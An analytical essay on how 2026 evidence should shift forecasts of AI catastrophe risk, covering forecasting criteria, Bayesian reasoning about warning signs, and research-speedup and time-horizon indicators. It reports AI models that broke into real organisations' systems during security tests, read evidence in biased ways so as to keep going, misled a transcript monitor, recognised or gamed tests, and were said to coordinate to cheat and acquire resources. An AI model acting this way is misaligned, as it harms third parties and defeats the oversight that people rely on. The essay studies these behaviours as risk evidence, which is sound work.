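| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% / 5% | Not met |
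| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | Not met |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | Not met |
| China and Taiwan are in armed conflict | 30% / 25% | Not met |

The Navier–Stokes solution is the kind of result the first criterion describes, although under its wording researchers at Open Philanthropy decide whether it counts. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group did. But most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and in the tournament the superforecasters predicted the olympiad result less accurately. So the two surprises in AI mathematics support opposite conclusions about which side forecasts AI better.

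The arguable cases depend on wording. Coding agents can easily produce 10,000 lines, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict conditions. In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, and most people wouldn't call an 80% success rate reliable. The leading three labs are American, but a panel might put DeepSeek or another Chinese company fourth. Under the shutdown criterion, a single act of unprompted hacking counts as seeking power, so the verdict could depend on whether stopping one test run counts as disabling the system.

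Some of the unmet criteria have nearly been met. OpenAI raised its own rating of its models' autonomy from "low" to "medium" in 2025, but the METR criterion requires an evaluator to find three specific abilities under realistic conditions. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, they were already on the market and the order was an export control rather than a testing rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and OpenAI has called for slower development, but these are the companies' own decisions, and the criterion requires enforced agreements between countries. Other criteria are far from being met. Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, was talking in November about a possible AI takeover within a year. Investment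 has soared, with the largest cloud companies on course to spend around $800 billion in 2026.

If none of the eleven unmet criteria is met by the deadline, the sceptics will have the better record on ten of them and tie on the other, because they gave lower probabilities to almost everything. The testing rule would favour them by a factor of 4.5, since they gave a 90% chance of no such rule and the other group gave 20%. The other ten criteria combined would favour them by a factor of only about three, even if we treat them as independent. The testing rule, which would improve the sceptics' record most, is a political criterion and one of the six that the median person in each group thought had no bearing on the risk.

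Some questions can't be answered until 2030. One is whether AI can beat a team of ten superforecasters on 100 set questions. Another, the sceptics' most informative indicator, is whether superforecasters will by then put the risk at 5% or more.

### Have beliefs moved?

Nobody seems to have gone back to the 22 participants to ask whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. For the mathematics criterion, the predicted changes would be hard to detect anyway. The median concerned participant expected to be very slightly less worried after AI solved a famous mathematics problem, and the median sceptic expected their risk estimate to rise from 0.10% to 0.12%.

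The institute's panel is better evidence of how people change their minds, because the same people answered the same question twice. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, members forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

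The gap between the groups therefore halved in nine months, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters moved up. This makes sense if they were responding to evidence, since they had been more wrong about AI progress. It is also more convergence than months of argument produced in either the tournament or the follow-up. But 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. The scale also measures how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good, so a cure for most diseases and a global catastrophe could both rank near the top.

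There is no comparable pair of answers about danger. The 2022 experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the 2026 panel gave 5%, but the two groups were made up of different people, so the drop may reflect only who took part.

The most dramatic revisions of 2026 were to forecast dates. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The group's dates moved only slightly earlier in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all forecast that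 AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their reversal also shows how provisional a track record can be. In February they had judged that events were running well behind their 2027 scenario, but by November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of it. Other forecasters moved the same way. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

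In September the Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, also took up AI risk. But the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions extinction only in passing before turning to overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in AI. Economists' worries about those financial risks would not show whether their views on extinction had changed.

An earlier date can raise someone's estimate of the danger, and we can use the panel's conditional forecasts to estimate by how much. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's figures for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, ignores the paths in between, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Their estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. That is a large change for one year's news, but smaller than the difference between experts and superforecasters in 2022.

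The same news could widen the gap between people who already disagree sharply. One of the 2023 questions was about an AI that, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better than it is at writing AI. There is no known case of this, but of the study's questions it is the closest to the self-accelerating research that the AI Futures Project now expects. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would move to 0.21% and the median concerned participant's to 30%.

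## Which signals mislead?

Suppose an event would happen in 90% of the worlds that are heading for an AI catastrophe, and in 60% of the worlds that aren't. Its likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. If it happens, someone who puts the risk at 20% should move to 27%, and someone at 0.12% should move to 0.18%. That holds however alarming the event is, and even if the more worried person predicted it in detail. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 10/40, and the same two people should drop to about 6% and 0.03%. Because the event is common even in safe worlds, its absence is stronger evidence than its occurrence, though absences usually get less news coverage.

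### What sets off a false alarm

People tend to think hard about how likely a warning sign would be if long-run AI risk were high, and forget to ask how likely it would be if the risk were low. That second probability is often higher than it looks. Researchers hunting for dangerous behaviour build situations that make it likely, so it can appear in tests even if the long-run risk is low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, allows for this in its five warning levels. Signs that appear only in research or controlled tests reach level 1, while level 2 requires isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem.

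If a model breaks into a computer after someone asks it to, that is evidence of skill but little evidence of disobedience. A mistake in setting up an exercise can also cause a real incident, even if the model hasn't changed.

People sometimes blame AI for things it didn't do. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within about a week. Mathis (2026) raised the suspicion in a headline, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* A day later, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. AI was indirectly connected, since AI tools keep finding security flaws and hurried repairs can cause new glitches. A forecasting question might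 well have resolved yes that week if it relied on press coverage, but it would not have if it required AI to have caused the outages directly.

### The break-ins of 2026

A harder case is Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The company found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard for these tests.

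In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security firms that check new software, and the model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter a database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems after its own target had shut down. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

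In July Anthropic described all this as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Security specialists mostly agreed. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar drew the same lesson as from a recent OpenAI case, that the company had failed to contain its test. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst who joked that Anthropic was boasting. More worryingly, the model might have been reckless and would have carried on whether or not the targets were real, or it might have had hidden aims and written about a simulation to cover them.

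These readings lead to different predictions. If the setup explains everything, a model that learns it is on the real internet should stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) tested this by replaying Mythos 5's run from chosen points with small changes.

| Change to the replayed run | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added strong hints that the internet was real | Said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but took the harmful step about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
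| Added one line stating outright that the system was real | Never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Added a reminder of the task's limits just before the action | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

The first row is hard to explain as an innocent mistake, because the hints changed what the model wrote but not what it did. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs, but usually didn't once it had committed to a plan.

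A separate case also counts against the setup explanation, because misconfiguration cannot account for it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

Telling recklessness from hidden aims is harder. An AI with hidden aims would presumably do things that didn't help with its task, try to conceal them, or refuse to leave the task when offered the chance. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises, no concealment and no coordination between copies. When researchers gave the internal model a way to abandon its task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The model seems to have been trying too hard to finish its work.

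A few results are weak evidence for the opposite view. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was promised that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The output of tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also suggested "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model was writing about a simulation. But that output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

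Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and concluded that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regards both as more severe forms of problems it already knew about. This seems the best-supported interpretation, although Anthropic was investigating its own product and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently. More replays by outsiders would help, especially replays that reward the model for something other than the task and test whether it pursues that other goal when it expects nobody to notice.

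A single good outcome can mislead as easily as a single bad one. In the July account, the internal model recognised a real company and stopped without prompting, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

A count of incidents can also mislead. The July incidents involved only six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, mainly because the situation that led to the behaviour rarely came up. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

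In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think the summer's events support their view that AI risks will develop gradually, because the rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give a much darker account of the same summer, in which swarms of OpenAI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

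Both sides say the incidents fit their theory, so the incidents do little to show which side is right. They are better evidence about how well pre-release tests detect misalignment. Anthropic tested these models before release and says the tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

### False calm

A test can reassure people only if a dangerous model is more likely to fail it than a safe one. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it mistakes the test for real use and 95% of the time if it recognises the test. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and then sees it pass, should lower that estimate to 5% if a dangerous model would never recognise tests, but only to 13% if it would recognise half of them. If it would recognise them all, the estimate should stay at 20%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August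 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The break-ins complicate the usual worry because the models behaved worse when they thought they were in a test. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time in the simulated scenario, and only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. They might have behaved better in a real setting, in which case the 30% is partly a false alarm. But Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it was not, so nobody can simply discount the result.

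Monitoring can fail for a related reason. Anthropic checked whether one of its automated monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

Outsiders don't hear about some incidents until months after they happen. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, and that the company began to disclose this only at the end of July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic hadn't noticed. Someone who took the absence of news in June as evidence of safety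 would have overlooked incidents that had already happened but weren't yet public.

Precautions also make a lack of incidents harder to interpret. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Suppose that without such measures there would be an 80% chance of another break-in next year if the world is on a dangerous path, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the world is on a dangerous path would then lower that estimate to 6% after a year without a break-in. If the precautions prevent three out of four break-ins, the chances of a break-in fall to 20% and 5%, and the same quiet year lowers the estimate only to 17%. The precautions may also have made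 the world safer, but that depends on whether they would still work on a much more capable model, and the quiet year is poor evidence about that.

Some indicators improve because developers train on them. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show anything more than that models learned to game the tests during training. Similarly, if training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, a model's written reasoning becomes a less useful sign of what it will do. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary on the August document, lists such grading pressure among the company's disclosures.

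On Anthropic's measure of biased reasoning, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and the two newer models about 1.7. The improvement is more believable because Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the newer models, so they can't have improved merely by being trained for this test. Improvements in future models will be less believable, because Anthropic has now added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks, including an impossible exercise much like the ones that went wrong.

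### Low risk for a reason that may not last

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside opinion that METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the claim that, as of July, the models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

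The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. The reason METR gave for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires a model to be both able and inclined to cause one, and that there is a 1% chance that it is able. Someone who gives a 1% chance that it is inclined gets a risk of 0.01%, and someone who says 50% gets 0.5%. Both might call that low. Once the model is certainly able, their estimates rise to 1% and 50%. Years without a catastrophe while the model was probably unable to cause one would not have settled their disagreement about whether it was inclined to.

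It is also getting harder to check that capabilities are still limited. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, they were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the warning should have come about four months earlier.

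### When silence is evidence

The hardest theory to test is one that predicts good behaviour until late. An AI with aims its developers dislike has a reason to behave well while they can still retrain it or switch it off. On this theory, it would cause trouble only once it could expect to succeed.

The numbers below show how that affects the value as evidence of a quiet year, meaning one without a serious incident. Someone initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. In dangerous worlds of the early kind, where AI misbehaves openly long before it can do serious damage, the chance of a quiet year is 50%. In safe worlds, and in dangerous worlds of the late kind, it is 95%.

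| How the 20% divides | Risk after one quiet year | Risk after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| All early | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| Half early, half late | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| All late | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the risk falls for a few years and then levels off near 11%, because quiet years rule out nearly all the scenarios in which disaster comes early but none of those in which it comes late. Two people who agree on the 20% can therefore disagree completely about what five quiet years would show about the risk.

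A lack of reports is stronger evidence about what AI can do than about whether it has hidden aims. In its June progress report, METR (2026) counts "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its grounds for judging capabilities. Millions of people are trying to get as much work as they can out of these models, and most would happily show off the results. If a model could do some valuable job unaided, somebody would probably have demonstrated it. No comparable group of people has both the means and the motive to expose a model's hidden aims.

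Some people worry about rare misbehaviour, whether or not it comes late. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's AI does roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He believes that even if this remained true, the risk of existential catastrophe would exceed 10% because of the few inputs on which it doesn't. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed and attributed most of the risk to systems that have large unintended goals all the time.

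A large enough search can test for some rare behaviour. If a model does something terrible on one input in a million, a million random inputs have a 37% chance of missing it, and three million have a 5% chance. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were very rare in the settings it searched, assuming the search could detect them. But it is no evidence of how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, such as a real opportunity to take control of something important.

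### The charge that nothing could count against it

Sceptics find this too convenient because it lets people take misbehaviour as evidence that models are dangerous and still suspect well-behaved models of hiding the danger. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, makes a related complaint about predictions of AI-driven cyberattacks. He compares them to thirty years of American warnings about digital catastrophe, in which people treated disaster as inevitable and cited the worries of serious people as evidence that everyone should worry.

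Some people are rightly criticised for becoming more worried after both good and bad behaviour, which is inconsistent. Lawson's point about worry also applies to the 2023 follow-up, in which each side trusted mainly its own experts. Worried people who cite each other's worry can end up counting the same argument several times.

But a consistent believer in the late theory expected good behaviour, so seeing it changes their view little. They don't have to claim that it confirms the theory. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, takes roughly this position. evhub thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. In the discussion RohanS started, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about doing what was intended on most inputs would also be true of human slaves. His question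 suggests that obedience is weak evidence of shared aims when the one obeying has little choice.

The late theory also has consequences that people can check early. It predicts that a model has hidden aims before they show in its behaviour, so researchers can train models to have such aims and see whether auditors find them. Anthropic's risk report bases part of its case on experience with deliberately training misaligned models. Suppose auditors detect 80% of planted aims and raise a false alarm on 10% of clean models. A clean audit would then lower someone's suspicion that a model has hidden aims from 20% to about 5%, if accidental aims are as easy to find as planted ones. That is a big assumption, and people who believe the late theory tend to doubt it.

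Clumsy incidents also count against the strictest version of the theory. In the half-and-half example, one serious incident in the first year would raise the overall risk from 20% to 58% but lower the probability of the late worlds from 10% to about 5%. Anyone who thinks such incidents are also common in safe worlds would change their estimates much less. The sound part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is that people have more chances to correct AI's faults if it can't avoid revealing them while it is weak.

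The theory that danger appears late can be tested only if its believers name the abilities that would make a takeover possible. If widely used AI then clearly has those abilities for several years and still behaves well, that will be strong evidence against the theory. If believers respond by repeatedly raising the threshold, the sceptics will have been right about them. Until that test has been run, a risk estimate based on the theory depends on the argument behind it, and its holders shouldn't expect a few years of good behaviour to persuade anyone either way.

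### Will warning shots come, and will anyone heed them?

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alert people and small enough to survive. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that flawed AI makes warning shots likely. The first system to attempt a takeover may not be the one most able to succeed, since an overconfident or faulty system may attack too early and fail. Suppose a hundred systems have hostile aims, and each has an independent 2% chance of attacking too early. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. If all hundred are copies of one model, they may all make the same decision, and the chance could be as low as 2%.

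Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they answer "Maybe" and doubt that a warning would be enough. After the Apollo 1 fire killed its crew, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong and fix it. Air crash investigators understand aircraft well enough to keep fatal accidents below one in twenty million flight hours. AI developers have no comparable understanding of their systems. Anthropic's investigation partly supports this. It found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find that extra alignment training reduced the bias and that leaving out some of that training had probably been a mistake.

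Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that it is a fantasy to expect people to see a smaller AI disaster, realise that the safety advocates were right all along, and do what they suggest. She thinks advocates have to make the case themselves and can't rely on an accident to persuade people.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic called the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots", two leading companies slowed part of their training, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction as fierce considering how small the harms were, so anyone who expected people to ignore the incidents was wrong. But people drew different conclusions from the warning. Kapoor and Narayanan want more effort to go into controlling AI agents from outside, and think extra spending on that is likely to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. If the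 deeper problem is the models' goals, a response that mainly repairs test environments will prevent the next embarrassing incident without reducing the danger.

A major attack may provide a larger warning. Lawson cites an October *Axios* report that AI companies expect one within six to twelve months and are rehearsing for the day after. They think it would most likely cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Unlike the theory of late misbehaviour, this forecast has a deadline, October 2027. If no such attack happens by then, the companies will have to show that their precautions prevented it or admit that the forecast was wrong.

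## Which AI indicators are good enough to use?

Despite its deadline, the AI companies' forecast of a major attack would make a poor indicator. Sceptics also expect criminals to use AI, so an attack wouldn't embarrass them. An indicator that can narrow the dispute has to pass five tests:

1. It resolves by a stated date, early enough to affect decisions.
2. Investigators can establish what caused the result.
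3. The two camps give it clearly different probabilities.
4. Either outcome would be informative.
5. People with a stake in the result can't easily produce the answer they want.

Two camps can disagree about how likely an event is and still probably learn little from the outcome. Suppose concerned people give it a 5% chance and sceptics 0.5%. If it happens, that favours the concerned camp's theory by a factor of ten. But it most likely won't happen, which would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.05. If the two camps instead give it 80% and 30%, both outcomes are informative, because the event happening favours the concerned camp by a factor of 2.7 and its not happening favours the sceptics by 3.5. Even then, the side that predicted better has only shown that it better understands how AI develops, so each side also has to say in advance how the result would change its estimate of the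 danger.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over AI research, and progress then accelerates sharply. The matching indicator is how many times as fast AI progress is now as it was before AI contributed much to it, counting only the speedup that AI caused.

The best measurement comes from one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data on its models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

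In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project converted these findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Their figure is derived from METR's evidence, so it is not a second measurement. It surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year.

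The estimate of AI's share is shakier than the estimate of the pace. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but commentators disagree about which period that was. Cotra gives the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, while Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, and that much of the most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations.

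People also use "speed-up" for different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from a doubling of overall progress to how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, then:

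pace of algorithmic improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, a two- to threefold improvement requires four to nine times as much labour, because labour has to rise by the square of the improvement. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for researchers using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

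Estimates for coding alone are lower and further apart. In August the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median estimate as 2, with a lower bound of about 1.04 from a METR study. METR thought that study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April averaged 4. A question about whether AI had "doubled the speed of AI research" could therefore resolve yes or no on the same day, depending on which of these estimates its author meant.

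The main weakness is that the company under study controls the data. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Whether the figure reaches 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The threshold gives the company a reason to prefer a figure below 2, though this doesn't show that anyone lowered the number.

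The two camps do make different predictions for this indicator. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues suggest that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. People who think of AI as an ordinary technology expect slow experiments, scarce computing power and work that is hard to check to limit the speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Either a further surge or a stall in 2027 would count against one of these views.

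### A test of research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one research skill, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task is the standard.

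The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed to reach the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Progress in the same runs looks much less dramatic if we ignore the time taken and compare only the final results with the expert's. By that measure, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because a model can match the expert in half the time and then improve little further. Both are legitimate, so unless an indicator specifies one in advance, each camp could cite the trend that supports its view.

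The tasks are also tidier than most research, since scoring a solution typically takes under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, although four tasks were too few for statistical significance. They also checked 540 of the models' solutions for originality and found none with a component new to the literature, but the human experts' solutions had none either.

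TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers part of that choice, using experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time, so it can't serve as a precise standard.

TasteVal shows what a model could contribute to research, whereas METR tried to estimate how much a company had sped up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast on large, messy projects as on their own.

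### How long a task models can finish alone

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A stricter version requires 80% success. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test. In May, Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success.

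METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

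The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single reading. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applies to the May figure, the true horizon could be from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

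A more basic problem is that the two sides make similar forecasts. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Superforecasters expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks by 2028 and experts by 2030, so the group that has usually been less worried about AI expected faster progress.

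Both sides can also be wrong together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the same panel, surveyed in late 2025, expected scores on a hard coding benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. A result like that should make everyone expect faster progress, but it doesn't favour either side.

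It is also unclear what a given horizon would mean. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being far messier than a benchmark.

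### How often models do serious things nobody wanted

The rate of break-ins during ordinary use is a more relevant indicator than the break-ins during tests that get attention. A workable definition is the number of serious actions that neither the developer nor the user intended, per million tasks customers give to AI agents.

There is no good public estimate of this. The closest is Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further incident as serious as the four break-ins. If those transcripts were a random sample of real use and the search caught every case, the rate of such incidents would be below about one in 160 million transcripts, with 95% confidence. If the search caught half the cases, the limit would be one in 80 million. If it caught only 1%, roughly the share of actions that one of Anthropic's monitors flagged in the Mythos 5 incident, the limit would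 be one in 1.6 million. Outsiders can't tell which of these limits is closest to correct.

A low rate of misbehaviour wouldn't settle much, because sceptics of AI risk would see it as evidence that the technology is reliable, while people who expect AI to misbehave only once it can succeed would have predicted the same rate. The rate also depends on what customers ask for, so it could double because more people let agents manage their servers, even if the models didn't change.

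A more useful indicator is whether misbehaviour rises or falls as models grow more capable. Researchers can put successive models in the same situations, count how often each takes a serious unintended action, and compare the results with a general measure of capability. Because the situations stay fixed, changes in customers' habits can't affect the results. Researchers can also train otherwise identical models with and without a particular safety measure to test whether that measure caused a change.

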